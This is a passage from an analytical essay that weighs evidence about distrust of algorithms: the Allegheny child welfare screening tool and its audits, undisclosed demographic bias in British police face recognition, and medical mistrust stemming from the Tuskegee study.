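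*Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) describes a workshop scenario about a young mother. Participants approved of offering her support such as home visits. But they perceived it as a threat to tell her that mothers like her had a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child, and as a bigger threat to say 4 in 5. They wholly opposed mentioning a statistical tool. Their reaction makes sense because, unlike a doctor who quotes the risk of a heart attack, an agency that quotes the risk of removal is predicting its own conduct.

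Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* whether agencies should use such models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen were parents with experience of the system and 20 had worked or trained in child social work, with some overlap. Most were Black or Latina women in New York or California, so they were not describing Allegheny County in particular. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and an organisation for affected parents, and this probably attracted critics.

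Of the 32 participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six participants did not trust the agencies to make unbiased decisions, and only one did. The workshops began with a ten-minute explanation of how the models work, and participants' opinions hardly changed between the surveys before and after. This result does not support the idea that the distrust came from a lack of information, although a ten-minute explanation is a weak test of it.

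Many of the complaints were about the agencies rather than software. Participants said agencies punish families instead of supporting them. One parent described officials stripping her child and searching her cabinets. Another called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and took her child. One parent said communities hide their struggles for fear of such consequences, like the people with police records who avoid hospitals and banks.

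Other complaints concerned the models' inputs. Ten participants objected to demographic data or postcodes. Others pointed out that the models count a family's problems but not its strengths. The head of a private agency, who had been in foster care herself, argued that a family with six earlier cases is one the child welfare agency failed to help six times, so the number of cases measures the agency more than the family. Someone with access to a model can check whether it uses such inputs and how much they affect its scores.

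Although distrust of an agency usually reveals little about a particular model, it is relevant here because the model learns from the agency's decisions. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 children each include 100 in serious danger, and that the agency removes 100 children from the first group and 150 from the second because it is quicker to suspect those families. A model that predicted removals perfectly would give the second group higher scores on average and would pass any accuracy test based on removals. A complaint that the agency removes children too readily is therefore also a complaint about the model's training data, unlike a complaint that caseworkers are rude.

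### What the ACLU audit measured

The county gave the auditors anonymised records of reports from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables. It also gave them the weights of several versions of the model and three months of scores from early 2021. Most of the analysis concerns a variant of version 2 that was in use in July 2021. The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published.

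Their results on race include both simple counts and simulations. They counted a household as Black if the county had recorded at least one person in the report as Black.

| Result | Black households | Other households | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has ever been in juvenile probation | 27% | 9% | County records |
| Someone has ever been in the county jail | 65% | 40% | County records |
| Someone has ever been eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% | County records |
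| Labelled high risk | 33% | 20% | Later rule applied to old reports |
| Recommended for investigation, five or more people in the report | 47% | 30% | Later rule applied to old reports |

The county had no tool when these calls came in, so the last two rows show how the tool would have labelled the families. They are still informative because they use the county's model and rule unchanged.

Scoring a household by its highest-scoring child raises scores most for large families. If each child independently had a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, a one-child family would have a 15% chance of the high-risk label and a three-child family would have a 39% chance. The real increase must be smaller because siblings share much of their history. Black households scored higher on average than other households of the same size, so family size does not explain the racial gap.

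To test how the model treated disability, the auditors compared cases that were identical in every input except whether the alleged perpetrator had a record with the county's behavioural health services. Those with the record scored up to three points higher. Three points can move a child from 15, where the screener decides freely, to 18, where investigation is the default. The comparison shows directly how the model worked, but not how many extra investigations resulted, which depends on how many families were just below the threshold. The record is also a crude measure of disability. It covers mental health and addiction services, and the same diagnosis from a private doctor would probably not count.

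The auditors' most hypothetical results come from models that they retrained without certain records. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed from home above one who was not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Without the juvenile probation records, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, which means the model would rank two fewer of every 1,000 such pairs of children correctly. Removing the behavioural health records also lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

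They applied the same test to what they call "ever-in" records, which mark a family permanently. A night in the county jail, even without a conviction, still counts against a parent decades later, as does past eligibility for benefits. Without any of these records, the AUC was again 0.737.

The county therefore has little basis for arguing that the tool needs permanent marks to be accurate overall, although an average over all pairs could miss a record that is very informative about a few children. Removing the marks would also do little for racial equality. Among reports with five or more people, the gap between Black and other households fell only from 17.4 to 15.6 points. Other records presumably carry much of the same information, as the proxies in the Dutch student checks did. The audit provides stronger evidence that the permanent marks are unnecessary than that they cause the disparity.

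HRDAG titled its account of its part in the audit *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, but concluded that the tool could be discriminating against disabled parents. The evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports the title. A higher score for parents with a health record is a disadvantage, but whether it is unlawful discrimination depends partly on whether the record is relevant to the child's safety.

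### The county's defence

The county compares the tool with the process it replaced. Before 2016, screeners searched records by hand and had no standard way to weigh them. An older version of the county's web page, also titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, reports that screeners declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. In an Associated Press article republished by the Pulitzer Center, Erin Dalton, the department's director, said that nobody should have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with such imperfect information.

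This is a good argument for giving screeners help. But if the county used the model to rank the old cases, as seems likely, the two percentages show only how often screeners disagreed with the model. Screeners may have had good reason to disagree in some cases. For example, a screener who learned from the caller that a grandmother had moved in to look after the children could reasonably have dismissed a report about a family with a long record.

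The county also commissioned more outside scrutiny than most agencies do. Before the launch, two academics reviewed the tool's ethics and found it appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. A consultancy examined how staff were using it. Two Stanford researchers evaluated its effects in 2019 and again in 2023. The second evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, examined whether higher-risk children were more likely to be investigated and whether later reports and removals declined.

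According to the county's summary of the second evaluation, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023), differences in outcomes between Black and white children shrank, and suggestive evidence indicated that the difference in removals had disappeared. The county attributes these results to the tool together with the policy and practice changes around it, so the tool's own effect is uncertain.

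Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, tried to isolate that share with a difference-in-differences design. This design measures how much a gap changed after an intervention and subtracts the change in a comparison group that the intervention should not have affected. The researchers found that the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations, case openings and removals. The county's summary lists the paper among "other independent studies", but two of the three researchers designed the tool. Their result may still be right, but it is not outside confirmation.

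On disability, the county replied that the contested data helped predict removals and that parents with disabilities may need more support. In the ABA Journal article *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, Putnam-Hornstein said she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or by computer, that ignores parents' mental health and substance use. This is a fair reply to the claim that the software introduced the problem. But a caseworker can ask how a parent's depression affects the child, while the model can use only the fact that a record exists. Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, objects to such data because they describe parents' characteristics rather than their behavior.

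The county also told the Associated Press that it knew of no concerns about these variables from earlier evaluations or community feedback. This lack of known concerns is weak evidence that the variables are acceptable, because by the county's own account nobody sees the score after the call has been screened, so parents can hardly object to what went into it. In New York, where the child welfare agency also uses algorithms, only two of the thirteen parents interviewed for an article in Just Tech knew about them.

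### What screeners do with the scores

Researchers studied what would happen if screeners always followed the tool's scores, and first reported results in a 2022 paper led by Hao-Fei Cheng. The county then told them that the data contained errors, such as several identification numbers for one child, and sent a corrected set. The figures below come from the repeat analysis by Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. They cover reports where staff had a choice, and the period with the tool runs from 2016 to 2018, when the county used version 1.

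| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| If every child labelled high risk were investigated | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The researchers correctly conclude that screeners reduced the disparity that the tool alone would have produced. But the county never proposed to investigate everyone in the last row, who made up 58% of all reported children. The children whose scores triggered an investigation by default are more relevant to the county's actual policy. They made up 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, so the scores were clearly unequal. Yet the gap in actual investigations was about the same as before the tool was introduced. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) also found that the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children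 and rose slightly for white children.

These raw rates do not rule out the larger improvement that Rittenhouse and colleagues found, because the families reported to the hotline may have changed over the same period. But the rates are hard to reconcile with the fear that the tool would make investigations much more unequal.

The correction also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, following the tool would have been right 51.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the screeners. With the corrected data, the screeners were right 50.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the tool. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is more accurate. Because the finding changed with how researchers cleaned the data, neither the county nor its critics should rely on either result.

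Screeners told Cheng's team that they sometimes disregarded a high score if they thought it mainly reflected poverty. This involves some guesswork, since they cannot see the exact inputs. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of discussions among caseworkers elsewhere and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. Several parents in the workshops had made similar criticisms, but parents depend on caseworkers to act on them.

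### A randomised trial of a similar tool

The best evidence that such a tool can help children comes from a county in Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe a trial (sample of 4,681) that randomized whether the team reviewing a report could consult a score from 1 to 20. As in Allegheny County, the score predicted removal within two years. Teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

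Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Hospital records are a much better test of the tool than removals, because the agency doesn't produce them. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to piece together a family's history and could focus more on what had recently changed. In simulations, the algorithm alone would probably have done worse than staff who had access to it.

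Without the tool, staff investigated Black children far more often than others, even after the researchers accounted for risk. With it, they investigated fewer Black children with low scores, and harm to those children did not detectably rise. Differences in harm between racial groups also halved, but this change was not statistically significant. Black children made up about 4% of the sample, compared with 48% of the reported children in the Allegheny data.

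The trial does not settle the dispute in Allegheny County, because the Colorado tool lacked the features that critics object to most. It used only child welfare records that staff could already see, with no jail, health or benefits data, and no score made an investigation the default. The trial could even support the critics, since it suggests that a tool can be useful without those features. Vaithianathan's team built this tool too, and the trial is part of a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead. But Grimon and Mills registered their plans in advance and used outside hospital data, which limits how much those ties could have influenced the results.

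### The complaints to the Justice Department

In autumn 2022 several people complained to the US Justice Department that the Allegheny tool could discriminate against disabled people. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer, filed one of the complaints for Andrew and Lauren Hackney. In 2021 the Hackneys' seven-month-old daughter stopped eating properly, and they took her to hospital on their doctor's advice. The county then placed her in foster care. Lauren has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, which affects her memory, and Andrew has lasting effects from a stroke. According to Frank, a caseworker told the couple that "the machine has labeled you as high-risk" when they asked how to get their daughter back.

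If the caseworker said this, the remark conflicts with the county's assurance that scores are not shared beyond the call screeners. It would not show that the score led to the removal, because a different worker investigates after the screening and a report about a dehydrated baby might have led to an investigation whatever the score. The county could test part of the Hackneys' suspicion by recalculating the score without the health records and checking whether the result crosses a threshold.

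Frank told the ABA Journal that the Justice Department opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment, and no outcome is public. In 2024 it concluded that Arizona's child welfare agency had discriminated against disabled parents, and in one case it criticised the agency for relying on stereotypes rather than the mother's actions. The Arizona finding shows that the Hackneys' fear was reasonable, but it isn't evidence about Allegheny County's model.

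The Hackneys have also sued. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes needless removals, reports that a federal judge has refused to dismiss the case, though the claims remain unproven. Their lawyer alleges that the county has a policy of ending the rights of intellectually disabled parents. According to TribLive, the accusations also include that the agency offered to help the foster parents adopt the child. NCCPR notes that all the defendants are human, and a court could find for the Hackneys on all these claims without ruling on the algorithm.

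### Which objections the evidence supports

The best-supported objections are to particular inputs. The model added points for a health record that only users of public services have, and it could have dropped the inputs that count against a family permanently with almost no loss of accuracy. The county could correct these faults without giving up the tool. An auditor would do well to start with the current version, since most of the published evidence concerns models that the county has replaced.

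The evidence weakens the prediction that risk scores would make investigations more racially unequal, at least while screeners can disagree with the scores. It also weakens the claim that a model trained on a biased agency's records can only reproduce the bias. In Colorado, staff who had risk scores appear to have treated Black children with low scores more fairly than staff who didn't have them. The objection that removal from the home is a poor measure of harm is still sound, but researchers can use hospital data to partly test the consequences of relying on that measure.

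Accuracy tests cannot settle whether a parent's use of public services should ever count against them, or whether the agency should have so much power over poor families. Some of the parents and caseworkers in the workshops wanted to use the data instead to evaluate agencies, or to decide who should get help with childcare and housing. Others feared that even these uses would widen surveillance, and a few wanted to abolish the system. Opponents have stopped similar tools elsewhere. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers blocked an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, and Oregon gave up its own child welfare tool in 2022 over concerns about racial equity.

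## Undisclosed bias in British police face recognition

Allegheny County gave outside auditors its data, and they published their findings. In Britain, police leaders learned in September 2024 that a national face recognition tool made more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The public did not learn this until December 2025, and forces used the tool in the meantime. People who had suspected racial bias in police face recognition were right about this tool. But police scan crowds with different software, and the evidence that it is biased is much weaker.

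### Searching photographs and scanning crowds

After a crime, police may have a picture of a suspect from a security camera, a doorbell or a phone. In a retrospective search, software compares this picture with photographs of people police have previously detained. In live recognition, cameras scan every passing face and alert officers to anyone who resembles a person on a watchlist. An official factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), lists a third type, in which officers who have stopped someone photograph them to check their identity.

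According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the Police National Database. The database holds about 19 million custody photographs. A trained operator looks at the faces the software returns and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence. Live recognition is less widespread. Parliament's research office, POST, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using it in March 2026.

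Retrospective searches and live recognition expose different people to mistakes. A retrospective search can only match someone in the database, so it puts at risk people whom police have detained before, whether or not they were convicted. Live recognition can lead officers to stop anyone who walks past the camera.

In both uses, the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match only if the score reaches a set threshold. Suppose the right person's photograph scores 0.70, because the camera image is blurred, and a stranger who looks similar scores 0.65. A threshold of 0.60 returns both, 0.68 returns only the right person, and 0.75 returns nobody. In the next search the right person may score 0.62 and the stranger 0.66, and then no threshold returns the right person alone. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones.

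The error rate also depends on how many photographs are searched. If a stranger's photograph had a 1 in 100 million chance of scoring above the threshold, a watchlist of 10,000 photographs would produce a false alert for about one passer-by in 10,000. A live camera that scanned 100,000 faces would then produce about ten false alerts. A search of 19 million photographs with the same threshold would return a wrong person about 17% of the time. An error rate measured on one system is therefore a poor guide to the error rate of another.

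### What the National Physical Laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned the test of the database tool in winter 2023 from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. One of the laboratory's measures was the false positive identification rate, the share of searches that return someone even though the person in the picture is not in the database. At a lower threshold setting, the laboratory found these rates:

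| Person in the picture | False positive identification rate | Expected false results per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 |

The last column assumes that none of the 1,000 people is in the database. In that case, a search would produce a false result once in 2,500 times for a picture of a white person and once in ten for a Black woman. The rate for Black people as a whole is only a little over half the rate for Black women, so the rate for Black men must have been far lower than the rate for Black women.

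An average would have hidden most of this. If 80% of the people searched for were white, 10% Asian and 10% Black, the overall rate of false results would be about 1%, which sounds tolerable, but Black and Asian people would account for 97% of those results.

The differences also affect how reliable a match is. Suppose that in 1,000 searches, the right person is in the database 100 times and the software finds them 99 times. If all the suspects were white, the other 900 searches would produce less than one false match, so officers could be nearly certain that a match showed the right person. Those 900 searches would produce about 89 false matches if all the suspects were Black women, and almost half of all matches would be wrong. An officer who had learned to trust the tool while looking for white suspects would trust it far too much when looking for Black women.

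The Home Office's summary says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances". The bias does depend on the threshold, and this error rate applies only to people who are not in the database. But police run a search because they do not know who the suspect is, so they cannot tell in advance whether those circumstances apply. The summary also includes the tool's success rate, which is over 99% when the right person is in the database, but the error rates for each group are only in the full report.

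Other face recognition software also has large disparities. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, cites research on the best-performing system as of March 2025. That system wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This ratio is not necessarily alarming, since 358 times a very small rate may still be small. The police tool's results are more serious because one false result in every 18 or 25 searches is a high rate.

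### The threshold that forces rejected

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded to the September 2024 finding by raising the threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that the council reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that the tool was producing too few leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledged in documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but also recorded the complaint that the results were now "of limited benefit".

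At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have reduced the number that returned a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. The value of what police lost depends on how many of the other 10,500 results included the right person. The laboratory's figures offer the forces some support. Even if every search had been for a Black suspect, a false positive rate of 5.5% could not explain a match rate of 56%. More than half of the searches must have found the right person, and the higher threshold must then have lost about three quarters of those correct matches, which would seriously harm victims of crime.

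This calculation assumes that the laboratory's error rates hold for the pictures police use, many of which are blurred or taken from a bad angle. If the rates are much worse in practice, a large share of the lost "leads" were people unconnected to the crime. The forces complained about the number of potential matches, which includes wrong faces as well as right ones. They could have run a few hundred randomly chosen searches at both thresholds and recorded how many of the extra matches led to the right person. The council restored the old setting within a month, which left little time for such a check.

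Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. That may have been true of this software, but a better algorithm can reduce false matches without losing as many true ones. The lower threshold was therefore justified at most until the software was replaced, and only if the operators and the regulator were fully informed of the error rates.

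### Who knew about the bias

There were signs of bias before 2024. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022, run after an update to the search algorithm, found that it produced more false positives for women than for men and performed differently across racial groups.

Ministers first learned of the laboratory's finding in October 2024, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The council lowered the threshold again that month. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication that October, and the Home Office released it on 4 December 2025. At the usual rate, police would have run about 350,000 searches between the threshold change and the report's release.

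The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in the last week of November 2025. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing nobody had told the ICO sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She added, correctly, that even a perception of bias can worsen mistrust, but by then the laboratory had measured actual bias.

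The Home Office has a partial defence, since a ministry may reasonably wait for a laboratory to finish its report before publishing it, and the final version did not exist until April 2025. But in September 2024 the police chiefs considered the finding solid enough to change a national setting, so it was solid enough by then to share with the regulator, which could have received it in confidence.

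The delay affected other people's judgements. In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. If the inspectors did not know about the bias, they recommended wider use of a tool without an important fact about it. If they did know, forces and the public deserved to hear about it alongside the recommendation.

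Members of the public were in a similar position. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) relies partly on a representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales about their attitudes to the technology. The ministry published that survey alongside the laboratory's report, as the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners noted (APCC, 2025), so respondents gave their opinions before the test results were public. Any who expressed trust in retrospective searches did so without having been told about the tool's known fault.

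### The Home Office's reply and the inspectors' findings

The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and had already bought a new algorithm. It said police had reissued training and guidance, and that trained officers reviewed every result before anyone took further action. According to the council documents, as of November 2025 forces had not reported any wrongful arrests resulting from a search of the database.

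Human review is a safeguard, but it does not remove the bias. If operators spotted nine in ten false results for every group, 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would still leave about ten false results, compared with 0.04 for white people, which is the same ratio as before review. Spotting false results is also hard, because the software has picked the most similar faces out of 19 million, so a wrong candidate will tend to look a lot like the suspect.

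The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence too. Police can question innocent people or search their backgrounds without arresting them, and Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people this has happened to. These people may never learn that a face search led officers to them, and if they don't, they have no reason to complain about the tool. Similarly, the Dutch students who objected to their penalties seldom mentioned how DUO had selected them.

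The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to investigate whether the bias had affected anyone. According to CaraComp's summary of the inspectorate's November 2026 report, officers had in some cases relied too heavily on a potential match without sufficient checks, and forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The inspectors also confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp adds that police do not always record their searches, though this may be its own interpretation.

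The first finding contradicts the assurance that trained officers carefully review every result. It shows that this safeguard sometimes fails, but not how often, or whether it fails more for some groups than others. The finding on photographs is related to bias because a search can still wrongly identify people whose photographs police should have deleted, and a larger database produces more false matches at any given threshold.

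The inspectors also counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is about 24,000 searches a month, close to the Home Office's figure for the national database, so both figures probably refer to the same tool. The Home Office and the police chiefs had refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The 74% match rate strongly suggests that forces had not gone back to the setting that produced a 14% rate. The kinds of pictures police search with may have changed since 2024, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

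### The replacement algorithm

The laboratory also tested the intended replacement, made by Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that at some settings the new algorithm is highly accurate and has no significant demographic variation. By November 2026, the Home Office had turned this finding into a claim that the algorithm is "without bias" (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

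The later claim goes too far. The laboratory's result applies to particular settings, and the Home Office's own summary says that changing them is "a matter of operational policy" for the police. Forces had already rejected a setting that greatly reduced the old tool's bias, because it gave them fewer leads. If they find the new tool's fair settings too strict, they will again be tempted to choose less fair ones. The laboratory's finding is still good news, since high accuracy at a fair setting would remove much of the reason to choose an unfair one.

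In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in use in 2026. It now plans to make it available to forces from 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the problem with the old one.

### What tests have shown about live recognition

The best evidence on live recognition is the same laboratory's 2023 test of NEC's NeoFace, an algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. At a threshold of 0.6, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in performance by race or sex. This is much better than the result for the database tool, so the December 2025 figures cannot be assumed to apply to cameras in the street.

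"No statistically significant difference" is a weaker finding than "no difference", particularly when errors are rare. If a test of two equally large groups produced two false matches in one and six in the other, the second group's measured rate would be three times as high. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time, so the difference would not be statistically significant. The 2023 result is therefore stronger evidence against disparities as large as the database tool's than against modest ones. It also applies only to the threshold tested.

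It also does not cover every force. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that Essex Police paused live recognition after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks. The pause does not prove that the cameras were biased. Essex deserves some credit for stopping while it looked into the risks, which did not happen with the database tool. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reported that ICO audits found better compliance with data protection rules in live than in retrospective use. This finding concerns how forces handle data and has little bearing on whether the software treats faces equally.

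Face recognition software with equal error rates across racial groups could still burden those groups unequally. If police placed their cameras so that the average Black Londoner walked past them four times as often as the average white Londoner, Black Londoners would face four times as many false alerts per person. Laboratory tests cannot detect this disparity because it depends on where police place the cameras.

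Correct matches can also be contentious. The Home Office reports that at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were correctly identified but not arrested. People will disagree about whether seven arrests justify those stops, and a lower error rate would not settle that disagreement.

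The benefits are similarly uncertain. The Home Office credits fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests in six months, and reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. The arrests resulted directly from the cameras, but the fall in crime may not have, since the announcement does not compare the area with similar ones that had no cameras.

### The Thompson and Carlo judgment

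On 23 February 2024, a live face recognition camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer, to a photograph of his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. Thompson says they held him for 30 minutes and that he fears another mistake.

His experience gave him strong reason to distrust live recognition, but it is weak evidence that the software is racially biased. Brothers often look alike whatever their race, and a system with equal error rates across races would also confuse some of them. The incident is stronger evidence that the human check can fail. The Home Office presents officers' judgement as the protection against a false match, but here the officers threatened to arrest the man the software had misidentified.

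Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition. They argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, in breach of the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*.

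The court decided that the policy limits this discretion enough. Police may use live recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or when intelligence suggests a wanted person will be at a particular place. The policy also sets out who can go on a watchlist and requires senior authorisation and an assessment of whether each use is proportionate. The judges contrasted it with the rules in an earlier case, *Bridges*. Those rules, which the Court of Appeal had found deficient, did not make clear who could be on a watchlist or where police could use the cameras.

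The ruling covers the policy rather than the technology in general. The claimants accepted that live recognition can be lawful and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. They challenged only the version adopted in September 2024, seven months after officers stopped Thompson. The court concluded that neither claimant's rights had been breached, but it did not examine how accurate the match was or how the officers behaved. It refused to admit expert reports on the reach and effectiveness of live recognition because they did not bear on the legal question.

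The claimants in Thompson's case did not rely on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect groups such as ethnic minorities. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal had found that South Wales Police breached this duty by not doing enough to check its software for bias. The judges in Thompson's case were not persuaded that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful, but nobody had asked them to decide whether the software discriminates. The police can cite the judgment as evidence that their rules are clear, but not that their cameras are unbiased, and the judgment does not cover the database tool.

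High Court rulings on such policies can be overturned on appeal. The court had also ruled for the police in *Bridges*, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2020.

### A withheld result as a reason for distrust

Someone who distrusted all police face recognition before December 2025 was right about the database tool but still has no proof of racial bias in the Metropolitan Police's live cameras. An auditor could have used the laboratory's tests to decide which tool to examine first, but not this general distrust, which applied equally to both.

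Police leaders and ministers knew that the face recognition tool was biased and did not tell the regulator, whose job includes holding them to account for such things. By withholding this, they failed in their duty to the public, whatever the software's error rate, and that failure is now public knowledge. It makes distrust of these institutions reasonable, although it is not evidence about the accuracy of any other tool.

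Publishing bad test results less often than good ones reduces the value of an authority's assurances. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of tests find a serious fault, and that within a year the authority publishes only 40% of those results and 90% of the rest. A result is then six times as likely to remain unpublished after a year if it is bad (60%) than if it is good (10%). For an unpublished result, the odds of a serious fault therefore rise from 3:7 to 18:7, a chance of 72%. If the authority published 90% of both kinds, the chance would stay at 30%.

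When an authority publishes every result promptly, the public has no reason to suspect the worst if a report is late. One late report does not prove that the Home Office routinely holds back bad results, and the reports on the old and new algorithms are now both public. But the Home Office's claim that the new algorithm is unbiased should count for less than the laboratory's published measurements, and no one can tell which measurements apply until police forces publish the settings they use.

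### Plans for a new law

On 4 November 2026 the government announced a law specific to police face recognition, after a consultation that had opened the day it published the laboratory's report. The government would set standards in a code of practice after consulting a new independent watchdog, which would advise on standards and could seek an injunction against a force that broke the rules. Police would have to use the technology proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, and any such tool would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, sex and race.

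William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked which safeguards Parliament would write into the law itself and which it would leave to a code of practice. He also asked who would decide whether a given use is effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

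An independent laboratory had tested the database tool and found the bias, but no one had a duty to disclose it, so a duty to test would not have prevented what happened. Webster had called in December 2025 for the timely publication of research and for the Home Office to keep regulators informed of any known risk of bias. The November announcement mentions no deadline for publishing test results and no obligation to send them to the watchdog. Without these, police chiefs could again learn that a tool is biased, change the threshold, and change it back before anyone outside heard of the problem.

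## Health care algorithms and the cost of distrust to patients

Patients who distrust health care algorithms can usually refuse care, and they may die as a result even if their distrust is reasonable. People who distrust police cameras lose little by it, since they can hardly refuse to have their faces scanned.

### Medical mistrust and the Tuskegee study

*Designing with Medical Mistrust* (Baseman, Huda and Arriaga, 2026) defines medical mistrust as the belief that health care providers or institutions are acting against one's best interest. It is usually a general distrust, and it has a long history among Black Americans. *Medical mistrust in racial minorities during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes doctors who tested unapproved vaccines on enslaved people, and medical institutions that kidnapped Black people to obtain bodies for teaching. Hospitals in parts of the United States were still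 legally segregated in the 1960s.

The best-known abuse is the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which the US Public Health Service observed 399 Black men with syphilis and 201 without it in Macon County, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972, according to Tulane University's *Health justice remains elusive 50 years after Tuskegee Syphilis Study*. Staff did not tell the infected men their diagnosis, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment in 1947. White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, adds that some of the men did receive penicillin, and that Black-run institutions, including a local hospital, helped coordinate the study. Involving a community's own institutions therefore does not guarantee that a project will treat that community well.

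The press exposed the study in 1972. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) estimated how the news affected Black men who had not taken part. They assumed that those living closer to Tuskegee would react more strongly, and made three comparisons at once: Black men with white men or Black women, before 1972 with after, and near Tuskegee with far away. In an invented example, Black men near Tuskegee went from five doctor's visits a year to four, while white men there went from five to five and a half. The gap grew by 1.5 visits. If it grew by 0.3 far from Tuskegee, the method would attribute the remaining 1.2 to the disclosure.

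Alsan and Wanamaker studied people aged 45 to 74. For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, Black men had 1.29 fewer outpatient contacts a year relative to white men and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women, a drop of 20 to 30%. Their death rate rose by about 3.6% relative to white men and 7.1% relative to Black women. The estimates imply that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, which would account for about 35% of the 3.9-year gap between Black and white men at that age in 1980.

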